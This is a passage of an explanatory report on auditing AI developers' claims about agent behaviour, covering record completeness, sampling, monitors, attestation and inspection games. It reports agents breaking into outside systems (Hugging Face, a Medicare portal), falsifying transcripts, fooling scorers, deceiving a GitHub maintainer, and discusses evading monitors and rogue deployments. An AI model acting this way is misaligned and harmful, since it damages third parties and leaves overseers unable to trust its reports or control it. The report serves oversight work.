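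OpenAI can withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the data are unfavourable. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims, and both will list the questions it couldn't assess.

### Working through the claim about internal use

The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use sounds precise, but two careful auditors could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether it is true. They would need to agree on some definitions first. (The ones below are illustrations, not Apollo's own.)

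They would have to name the models and checkpoints, because behaviour can change during training. ITPro reports that Apollo will examine selected models, some of them unreleased. The selection matters because a claim that left out OpenAI's internal research model would not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack.

The claim also needs a start date and an end date. If it covers only a single month, the auditor has less to read but also less reason for confidence, especially if the developer chose the month or had just repaired a known fault.

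"Internal use" is harder to define. It clearly includes an engineer asking an agent to fix some code, but it may or may not include training and testing. The Hugging Face attack took place during a test, so if internal use means only the everyday work of OpenAI's staff, the company could have truthfully made the claim the day after the attack ended. Testers often provoke bad behaviour on purpose, which is a good reason to treat tests separately, but the agents in July broke into a real company. A sensible rule might be to include any run that could affect something outside its sandbox, whatever the developer calls the run.

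An "attempt" should include failures. For example, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI says its agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. That should count as an attempt even though the institute lost nothing. It is less clear whether it was subversion. An agent that trespasses on someone else's website to finish its assigned task may not be working against its developer, at least not in its own reasoning. If it then hides the trespass from the developer, the case for calling it subversion is much stronger. Intent matters too, because an agent might delete a log to free up disk space.

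Finally, the auditors should describe in advance what would refute the claim. One example is a transcript in which an agent writes that a monitor would stop it and then switches the monitor off. Another is a network log showing that an agent sent files to an outside server, although its transcript contains only a false account of what it was doing.

With these decisions made, the claim might read:

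> Between 1 September and 30 November 2026, no agent running on models A, B or C, in any run that could affect something outside its own sandbox, knowingly took a step to disable, evade or mislead one of OpenAI's controls, or to hide such a step.

This version is clumsier than the original, but evidence can contradict it. The auditor and the developer should agree on the wording before anyone reads the transcripts. Otherwise, whoever dislikes the result can argue about what "attempt" meant.

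### One bad case and many clean ones

A single genuine attempt refutes the claim that there were none, but a sample of clean runs can't prove it. Suppose a developer has a billion runs on file and an auditor reads ten thousand of them, chosen at random, without finding an attempt. There could still be 100,000 attempts in the rest, since a sample of that size would miss all of them more than a third of the time. A billion runs is a realistic number, since OpenAI's own search for past incidents covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

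The auditor could in principle prove a claim about a past period, but only by reading every run, recognising every attempt and knowing that no run was missing from the record. No auditor of a large AI developer is close to being able to do this. It can honestly report only that it found no attempt in a certain share of the activity, using a method that catches a certain share of attempts.

Clean runs are still some evidence, particularly if they come from situations where an attempt was likely. A thousand clean runs in which the agent had an impossible task and a weak sandbox should reassure people more than a million in which it corrected spelling.

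Agents can falsify their transcripts, as some did in July. Auditors therefore also have to check that any apparent attempt they find really happened and, if they find none, consider whether one is missing from the record.

### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors call these two checks occurrence and completeness. They test occurrence by asking whether the events in the accounts happened, and completeness by asking whether the accounts include every event that should be there.

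Checking for invented entries and checking for missing ones run in opposite directions. Suppose a bakery wants a loan and may have invented some sales. The auditor picks sales from the accounts and looks for the delivery notes and payments behind them. But the bakery may also have left out some debts, and the auditor could check every entry in the accounts without finding them. To find missing debts, the auditor has to start with records from outside the accounts, such as the flour supplier's statements, and look for each bill in the accounts.

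An auditor can test occurrence by taking an entry in a transcript, such as an agent's report that a program passed its tests, and looking for the test output. To test completeness, the auditor needs an outside source rather than more transcripts, and the estimate is only as good as that source. After the July attack, METR started from messages on the agents' board and looked for the runs behind them, but the board could not have led METR to an agent that never used it.

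A large search can easily miss something, as Anthropic found. After the July attack, the company scanned 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found another set in which the model had also had internet access, which led to a fourth incident. That incident dated from January, when Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target in a hacking exercise and made its task impossible. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had relied on an AI agent to search the files because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic might have found this set sooner if it had first listed every test environment that could reach the internet and then looked for the transcripts from each one.

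### How to test the record for completeness

The auditor starts by listing every place where the system runs. These include the public service and the tools staff use every day, as well as places that are easier to forget, such as training runs, test environments, one researcher's experiment, or a contractor's cloud account. The developer can supply a first version of the list, but the auditor should check it against cloud bills and records of who copied the model's weights. Talking to staff also helps, because people mention new experiments to colleagues before anyone enters them in an inventory.

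For each place, the auditor collects the stored transcripts and compares them with sources that the agents don't write.

Computing use is the broadest of these. An agent can't run without chips, and companies usually meter chips closely because they use electricity and cost money. If a cluster was busy all weekend and has no transcripts for Sunday, the record is incomplete. But meters can't show what the chips were doing, and a small amount of activity can't be distinguished from normal variation in use.

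Network logs record which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. Auditors can use them to detect that a supposedly isolated run connected to outside machines. The logs are less useful when the agent has permission to browse, because a break-in can look like an ordinary website visit.

Records of credentials (passwords, access keys and temporary logins) show who received permission to use what. An auditor can match each credential to a run and ask about any left over. This matching won't reveal an agent that used somebody else's password.

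Outsiders can report things that nobody inside has noticed. ITPro, citing Reuters, reports that six independent investigators traced OpenAI's agents to ten more websites where the agents had left each other messages. The sites included a high-school teacher's chemistry pages and the personal sites of Polish technology workers. OpenAI said it was prioritizing the most severe cases and also examining "spam-like activity" of this kind. But most people who own a small website would delete a few strange comments without looking into them.

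These sources are useful only if the agents can't change them. The agents in July had broken into parts of OpenAI's internal infrastructure, so they might have been able to alter a log kept there. It's better to keep logs on a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. The developer also has to keep records long enough for auditors to examine them. When OpenAI replaced its compromised server in early July, it erased the agents' first message board.

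The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR has also asked developers to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically. An incident log would give auditors another list to compare with the transcripts.

Current agreements may not provide what this work needs. OpenAI's announcement lists some resources its assessors may receive, including checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. It doesn't mention computing bills, network logs or records of credentials. The list isn't exhaustive, and assessors can ask for more. But an assessor with only the listed items could study the transcripts closely and still not be able to tell how many were missing.

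### An invented reconciliation

Suppose an auditor wants to check one week of activity on one cluster. The meters show 500,000 chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip switched on for one hour. The developer has stored transcripts from 215,000 agent runs, which averaged 2 million tokens each. A chip on this cluster produces about a million tokens an hour, so an average run takes about 2 chip-hours, and all the recorded runs should have taken about 430,000. The auditor then tries to account for the remaining 70,000 chip-hours.

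| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total on the meters | 500,000 |
| Runs with stored transcripts | 430,000 |
| Chips that were on but idle, according to the scheduling system | 38,000 |
| Runs that crashed before saving a transcript, according to error logs | 17,000 |
| Tests whose transcripts one team had stored elsewhere | 9,000 |
| Unexplained | 6,000 |

The chips were busy for 462,000 of the 500,000 hours. The auditor can now read transcripts for 439,000 of those, or 95%, including the transcripts it found in the other team's storage. It knows that the crashed runs took place but not what the agents did in them. It shouldn't treat those runs as harmless, because an agent could crash its own run to get rid of the transcript.

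The unexplained 6,000 chip-hours are only 1.2% of the total, but they would be enough for 3,000 average runs. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July.

The 6,000 chip-hour remainder is also inexact. If the estimate for the recorded runs could be off by 2% either way, the error could be 8,600 chip-hours, which is more than the remainder itself. The missing activity could therefore be anywhere from zero to 14,600 chip-hours.

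Logins are easier to count. Suppose the cluster issues one temporary login per run and issued 228,040 that week. The stored transcripts account for 215,000 of these, the other team's tests for 4,500 and the crashed runs for 8,500, which leaves 40 unexplained. Of these, 31 show no activity and 9 were used to open connections to outside addresses, so the auditor should start with those 9. The small number of unexplained logins also suggests that most of the unexplained chip-hours are measurement error, since 3,000 hidden runs would normally have needed 3,000 logins. But agents could have shared a login or used a stolen one, as the July agents did at Hugging Face.

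### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The risk from 6,000 unexplained chip-hours depends on what agents could do with them. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined this for rogue deployments, in which unauthorised agents would use computing power without appearing in any record the developer knew to check.

The assessment covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals. Most risk assessments examine one model when it goes on sale, by which time the developer may have been using it internally for months. METR organised its evidence around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

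METR studied the means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that when progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. For example, they could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions, all of which an agent in hiding would need.

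For evidence of motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, private reports by the companies and its own tests. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Even an agent trying only to finish its task, though, could start a rogue deployment to get more computing power.

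METR studied opportunity partly by having one of its researchers act as a misbehaving AI model. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and tried to get past the company's monitors. Disabling or fooling them took only modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, while a model does much of its planning in its chain of thought, which monitors can read. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, and concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past them. This conclusion depends on models having to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, which METR found was true of the most advanced models at the time.

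METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Comparing meters with transcripts would probably have revealed a large rogue deployment, but a small one could fit inside the unexplained remainder, and deployments by agents start small. METR's reassurance also applies to a company that is already investigating, and something must first prompt that investigation. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the July agents until well after they had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents don't quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because people had launched them, but OpenAI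 still took days to notice what they were doing together.

### The Medicare portal

An agent can also break into a system during a run that the developer has properly recorded. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics, according to IT-Online. The model was not intended for release and ran without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

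Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent running on this model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could send commands to the server through the public page without a password, and used them to read internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI had planned the research, but it had not planned for the agent to break into the server.

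OpenAI learned of this when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review older records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Information Age, which reconstructed the timeline from government emails and text messages, reports that the agency's staff saw the email the following afternoon. They took the portal offline on 15 September.

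The agency hadn't noticed the break-in either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An auditor who asked in July whether any outsider had complained about this model would have found no complaint from Australia, because nobody there knew about the breach.

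Comparing transcripts with meters and logs might not have helped. OpenAI evidently had a record of the run, since it later found the breach in it. A network log would have shown a research agent visiting a government statistics site, which was its job, so someone had to look at what the agent sent to the site.

The case also shows why an auditor should check a developer's account against somebody else's logs. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 18 September, a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this, although the agency's security team was still reviewing its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything else. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The statement, as IT-Online reproduced it, listed credentials among the things the model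 had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but for more than two weeks the Australian government had a description of the breach from OpenAI that was wrong on an important point.

Searching old records is expensive. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, with AI doing most of the reading. The review found that agents had also obtained historical, non-public data about bushfires from a New South Wales government website in June. By then OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations. This may exceed the number of break-ins, because the company says it prefers to notify an organisation even if the information may have been public. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*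 quotes OpenAI saying it was working back through the records "month by month", so the number of organisations contacted was likely to rise.

### Confirming that the audited system is the one in use

An audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the Medicare breach because the agent ran on a different model with fewer safeguards. An auditor can also examine the right model in the wrong setup, or a version the developer has since replaced.

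*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an early Apollo Research proposal by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, argues that audits should cover the whole system, including the model's weights, the instructions it receives, the software that links it to tools or other models, and any database it can consult. It gives the example of a model that has no hacking ability of its own but gains some when its instructions include a manual for hacking software. Sharkey and colleagues think that even a change to the standing instructions could justify a new audit. OpenAI's experiments after the July attack support their argument. The models broke into infrastructure far less often under the instructions and software that customers get, so an auditor who tested only that setup would have learned little about the agents in July.

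The same proposal recommends an audit whenever a developer gives a system new opportunities to affect the world, such as internet access. It considers what a system could obtain as well as what it already has. For example, a model that can't add six-digit numbers on its own can do so if it can browse to an online calculator. The July agents had an opportunity of this kind because they could reach the internet through an internal server.

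The easiest way to identify a system is with a version record. A standard program turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. The auditor computes hashes of the weights, instructions and software it tested, and compares them with the hashes in the developer's deployment records. This takes very little work, but the developer writes those records, so a matching hash proves only that the developer recorded the version the auditor tested.

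The auditor can check this by running a random sample of transcripts from real use through its own copy of the model. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the recorded text came from the same model, most of its tokens should also be likely under the auditor's copy. A different model would usually produce a visible mismatch over a long enough text. This check takes about as much computing as reading the transcripts with a model of the same size. It can miss a very small change to the weights, because the same model gives slightly different probabilities on different hardware. It also can't detect activity that left no transcript.

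Secure hardware can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the result with this key, a procedure called attestation. The software can also compute a hash of the weights. An auditor can then check the signature with the manufacturer and compare the hashes with those of the system it audited. The slowdown can be small. Tests of Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 found that its secure mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But the developer needs suitable chips and has to set up its software for them, which is a large job for a company with many clusters.

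The bigger problem is that attestation works best against people who can't touch the machine. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, academic researchers built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the keys that sign attestations on recent Intel systems, which let them forge attestations. A customer renting a distant server may not worry much about this, but an auditor should, because the developer or its cloud provider owns the data centre. Attestation is still useful against mistakes and casual dishonesty, and inspections or cameras in the data centre would make tampering harder.

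Cryptographic proofs don't require anyone to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. The developer can then prove that a particular output came from running those weights on a particular input. The auditor can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights, which would also reduce the developer's fear of leaks.

Producing the proof is the slow part. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to fifteen minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, a pass that normally takes about a second to run. Proving has probably become faster since then, but leading models are much larger, and many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens. For now, a developer could realistically prove a few short outputs that the auditor picks at random, but not a week of agent activity. The proof also wouldn't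 cover the tools that the agent used unless the developer built proofs for those too.

All these methods identify a system the auditor already knows about. A developer could provide perfect proofs for one copy of a model while another copy ran elsewhere with different instructions. Sharkey and colleagues recommend tracking every copy of a highly capable model's weights and where each is stored. The auditor's best chance of finding an unrecorded copy is to look for the computing power it uses.

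## Choosing which activities to examine

Even an auditor with a complete record can't read all of it, since a team of people can carefully read only a few thousand transcripts. How much the auditor can conclude from a clean result therefore depends on how it chose which transcripts to read.

Suppose a developer's complete record for one month holds 10 million transcripts, and 40 of them contain a serious unplanned act, such as a break-in at another organisation. The auditor doesn't know about these 40. Its staff have time to read 3,000 transcripts, and we assume for simplicity that they recognise a serious act whenever they read one.

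### Random sampling

The simplest method is to draw the 3,000 transcripts at random. If a share p of all transcripts is bad, each draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of including at least one bad transcript is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. (This is exact only if the auditor could draw the same transcript twice, but the difference is tiny when the sample is a small part of the record.)

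In the example, p is 0.0004% and n is 3,000, which gives a chance of about 1.2%. If a hundred auditors each drew their own sample, all but one or two would probably find nothing.

A clean sample of n transcripts still limits how common the acts can be. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p, the true share, gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean transcripts, the limit is 0.1%. If the true share were any higher, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out clean. But a clean sample of this size does not rule out 10,000 serious acts among 10 million transcripts.

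The auditor would have to read about 750,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including even one of the 40. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about 60 years.

The limit depends on how many transcripts the auditor reads and hardly at all on how many exist. For the same reason, pollsters can describe a whole country from a few thousand interviews, but they ask about opinions that a large share of people hold. Random samples also work well for common behaviour in AI systems. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs in July had received work from one leading agent. With so few runs, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%, but the sample is enough to show that the practice was widespread.

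### Reading where trouble is likely

An auditor can often guess where the serious acts are. Suppose 500,000 of the transcripts come from agents that had a very hard task and a way to reach the internet, and 30 of the 40 serious acts are in this group. Drawing all 3,000 transcripts from this group raises the chance of including at least one serious act from 1.2% to about 16%.

Such guesses can rest on good evidence. Most of the tasks that came up on the July agents' message board were ones no model had ever solved, and anyone with the earlier test scores could have listed those tasks before the agents started.

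But with risk-weighted sampling, auditors find only the kind of trouble they expect. Few would have ranked the research on skin medicines that led to the Medicare breach as high risk. In the invented case, ten of the 40 acts are outside the risky group. It therefore makes sense to keep part of the sample fully random.

An auditor that reads a larger share of transcripts from some groups than from others can still estimate the total number of serious acts, as long as it records each transcript's chance of selection. If it read one transcript in 100 from a group, each serious act it found there represents about 100. If it read one in 10,000, each represents about 10,000, and the estimate is less precise.

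### Having a monitor read everything

The auditor could instead run a monitor over all 10 million transcripts and have people read what it flags. Suppose the monitor catches 32 of the 40 serious acts, a recall of 80%, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other transcripts. Because there are nearly 10 million of those, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in 300 is correct, so reading 2,000 of the flagged transcripts finds about six serious acts.

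The staff can use their remaining 1,000 readings on transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. These will almost certainly all be clean, but even then, by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 30,000, could be bad. The true number is eight, but the auditor can't tell that from its sample.

Planting known cases takes less effort as a way to check the monitor. If the auditor adds 50 transcripts of serious acts and the monitor flags 40, its recall on acts like those is probably between 66% and 90%. However, it is hard to make the planted acts resemble real ones that nobody has found yet.

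Combining the monitor with the risk groups helps much more than either alone. If the monitor performs equally well across the risk groups, it flags about 524 transcripts in the risky group, and 24 of those flags are correct. The staff could read every flagged transcript in that group first and use the rest of their 2,000 readings on other flags.

| How people spend their reading | Transcripts read | Serious acts they can expect to find |
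|---|---|---|
| Random sample of everything | 3,000 | 0.01 |
| Random sample of the risky group | 3,000 | 0.2 |
| Random sample of flags, plus 1,000 unflagged | 3,000 | 6 |
| Risky group's flags first, then other flags, plus 1,000 unflagged | 3,000 | 25 |
| Every flag | 10,000 | 32 |

The combined method would probably do somewhat worse than this in practice, because risky runs contain more activity that looks suspicious and so produce more false alarms. It should still do much better than reading flags at random.

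Careful automated review of every transcript is also expensive. The July investigators' AI agents cost roughly $300 per transcript, so reviewing 10 million transcripts at that price would cost $3 billion. A monitor that reads everything has to be far cheaper, so it will usually read less closely. The auditor can then save the expensive review for the transcripts the monitor flags.

### The financial auditor's risk model

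Financial auditors use a standard formula to decide how much to examine. It calculates audit risk, the chance of approving accounts that contain a serious misstatement, by multiplying three other risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it.

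PCAOB, the regulator for auditors of listed US companies, describes inherent risk and control risk as belonging to the company. An auditor can only assess them and adjust its own work. PCAOB's *AS 1101* requires a lower detection risk, and so more evidence, where the risk of misstatement is higher. Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%. It can then tolerate a detection risk of 25%. If it hasn't tested the company's controls, it has to assume they always fail, and the tolerable detection risk falls to 10%.

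In AI, a developer's sandboxes and monitors are controls, and an auditor who has tested them can reasonably read less. But the amount of reading required quickly becomes impractical. If the monitor in the invented case belongs to the developer, eight acts have got past it. Reading 1,000 unflagged transcripts leaves a detection risk above 99.9%, and the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million to reduce it to 5%.

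The risk model also requires an estimate of inherent risk. An accountant can draw on long experience of how often a given kind of firm misstates its sales. Nobody has a comparable history for a three-week-old AI model, and an estimate based on its predecessor may be badly wrong.

Multiplying the risks is a bigger problem, because it works only if each figure already accounts for the failures before it. If a developer's monitor and an auditor's AI reader each miss 20% of serious acts, and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of those acts get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same kinds of acts, as many as 20% could get past both. For example, an agent that disguises a break-in as routine work may fool both for the same reason.

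*The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns accountants against focusing on honest errors and neglecting how managers could commit and hide fraud. Usually only a few managers commit fraud, whereas a single tendency in an AI model can affect every copy of it.

Detection risk remains even when a monitor reads every transcript. Fieldguide, which sells software to accountants, notes that testing every record eliminates sampling risk, but an auditor who applies the wrong criteria still gets a file that looks clean. An AI monitor that looks only for stolen passwords could read 10 million transcripts and miss every act of sabotage in them.

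### Copies, clusters and changing conditions

The 1.2% figure holds however the 40 acts are spread through the record, as long as the auditor draws transcripts one at a time. But auditors may prefer to read in batches, since neighbouring transcripts share background that the auditor has to learn only once. If the auditor reads 30 batches of 100 consecutive transcripts, and all 40 acts happened in one batch, the chance of picking that batch is 0.03%.

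Clusters also make related acts easier to find, because once the auditor finds one act, it can look at the other agents that used the same server or account. In July, following messages from one run to another turned up participants much faster than drawing more runs at random would have.

Copies of a model are a bigger problem when the auditor wants to predict next month's behaviour than when the auditor is checking last month's record. Suppose 3,000 clean test runs cover 30 tasks, each run 100 times. If every copy handles a given task in the same way, the auditor has seen only 30 independent cases. The upper limit from the rule of three is then bad behaviour on about 10% of tasks, instead of 0.1%.

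Real copies vary somewhat. Statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per task and r measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 runs per task and an r of 0.1, 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.1%.

The same problem affects repeated audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those inspected. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three. But if the auditor misses the fault because the audit method can't detect it, three audits are no better than one. The book also concludes that catching more faults requires a higher detection rate or better targeting, "not more auditors". These calculations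 alone don't support that conclusion, because spotting every fault would raise the one-audit figure only to 40%, while inspecting 16 controls would raise it to 64%. The book's case rests on the low cost of automated checks.

Conditions can also change within the period. If the developer gives its agents a new tool on the last day of a 30-day month, only about 100 of the 3,000 sampled transcripts will come from after the change, so the limit for agents with the new tool is 3%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The typical variation while one model was in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

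Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat the finding as lapsed when those conditions change. If a finding is based on a sample of activities, the conditions should include the tools, instructions and kinds of task in the sample.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

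In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, few enough runs to examine in full. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, across 10 of the runs.

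In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found out because its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert reading. A random sample of ten runs would have had nearly a 60% chance of including a bad run.

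Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%, assuming the runs are independent. This rate averages over models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for one.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
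| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

These intervals are probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The nine runs may therefore be closer to one large event and a few small ones.

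The 8% rate does not apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to succeed. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Applying the rate to 10 million everyday transcripts would give an absurdly high prediction of about 820,000 such runs.

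The set-up doesn't fully explain this conduct, though, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task. The count shows that such conduct is possible, and it gives some reason to think that Mythos 5 was more prone to it than the other models under those conditions. Estimating the rate in everyday work would require a sample of everyday work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was "very difficult" to ensure that results from such tests reveal much outside their specific settings.

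### When the system expects a review

An AI system may behave differently when it expects a review, and so may the company that runs it. A sampling formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that inspection has no effect on how often bad acts occur. Economists and mathematicians study this problem with inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes them as situations in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who has an incentive to break the rules.

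In the simplest version, an agent chooses whether to break a rule and an auditor chooses whether to review the agent's run. Suppose the agent gains 1 from breaking the rule unnoticed and loses 9 if the auditor reviews its run. If the auditor reviews a share q of runs, the agent's average gain from breaking the rule is (1 − q) − 9q, which is zero when q is 10%. Suppose also that the auditor loses 1 by reviewing a run and 50 by missing a violation. If a share v of agents break the rule, the auditor loses 50v on average by skipping a review, so reviewing is worthwhile only when v is above 2%.

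Neither side can do well with a fixed choice. If the auditor reviewed every run, agents would comply and the reviews would be wasted, but if it reviewed none, all agents would break the rule. In the game's mixed equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with the auditor reviewing 10% of runs and agents breaking the rule in 2%.

If the penalty for a caught agent rises from 9 to 19, the auditor needs to review only 5% of runs, but agents still break the rule in 2%. That rate depends only on the cost of a review and the auditor's loss from missing a violation. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a game between an AI system that solves problems and one that audits it, and identifies it as the "paradox of penalties". In the example, halving the cost of a review would cut violations to 1%. If the auditor lost only 10 by missing a violation, violations would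 rise to 10%, which is another reason to worry about auditors who lose little when they make mistakes.

The auditor does better if it can commit in advance to a review rate. If everyone believes it will review 11% of runs, breaking the rule is no longer worthwhile. The auditor should announce the rate but keep secret which runs it will review. *Recursive Inspection Games* builds on an older game in which the inspector has a fixed number of visits and the other side can count them. Once the inspector has used them all, the other side can break the rules without being inspected. An auditor with one visit a year has this problem as soon as the visit ends. It can avoid this by deciding at random each month whether to visit, but its budget must then cover a year with more visits than expected.

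Stored transcripts also let the auditor choose which ones to read after the agents have acted. An agent can't know whether anyone will read its transcript, so it can only react to the overall chance of being read.

These games describe real agents imperfectly. The July agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, and many responded by trying to fool the scorer, an option the simple game leaves out. An expected review could therefore reduce open violations while increasing hidden ones. The auditor would find fewer violations whether agents had stopped committing them or had started hiding them.

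Agents can also share what they learn about the auditor. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) discusses models with one inspector and many people who influence one another, which is closer to the case of 1,200 agents with a message board. If one agent discovered that the auditor never reads transcripts longer than a million tokens, the rest could soon know it too. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) treats the audited system as the strategic player, against an auditor that commits to a policy over time. Auditors could use such tests to check whether a schedule is easy to exploit before they rely on it.

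### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

An auditor who records only whether each run in a random sample was good or bad loses information. Two prompts may both produce a harmless answer, but one might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

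One forecasting method starts by estimating the chance that each test prompt will produce the bad behaviour, either from the model's own probabilities for the next token or by running the prompt many times. It then measures how the highest chance rises as the sample of prompts grows. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10^−5. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. The method assumes that it shrinks by about the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the sample. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then have an exponent of about −3.5, or a chance of roughly one in 3,000.

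Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. For misuse, which they tested with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also forecast whether models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, and both sets of prompts always came from the same source.

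Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the method can badly underestimate the risk if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks. When they tried it on real users' prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated, for all eleven models, the highest chance of a reply that began with an offensive word. They propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, but this doesn't help an auditor if the developer hasn't done it.

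Other methods make the rare behaviour more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by adjusting a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. Sampling from the unsafe version and reweighting the results can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. With the ordinary model, it would take about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such answer.

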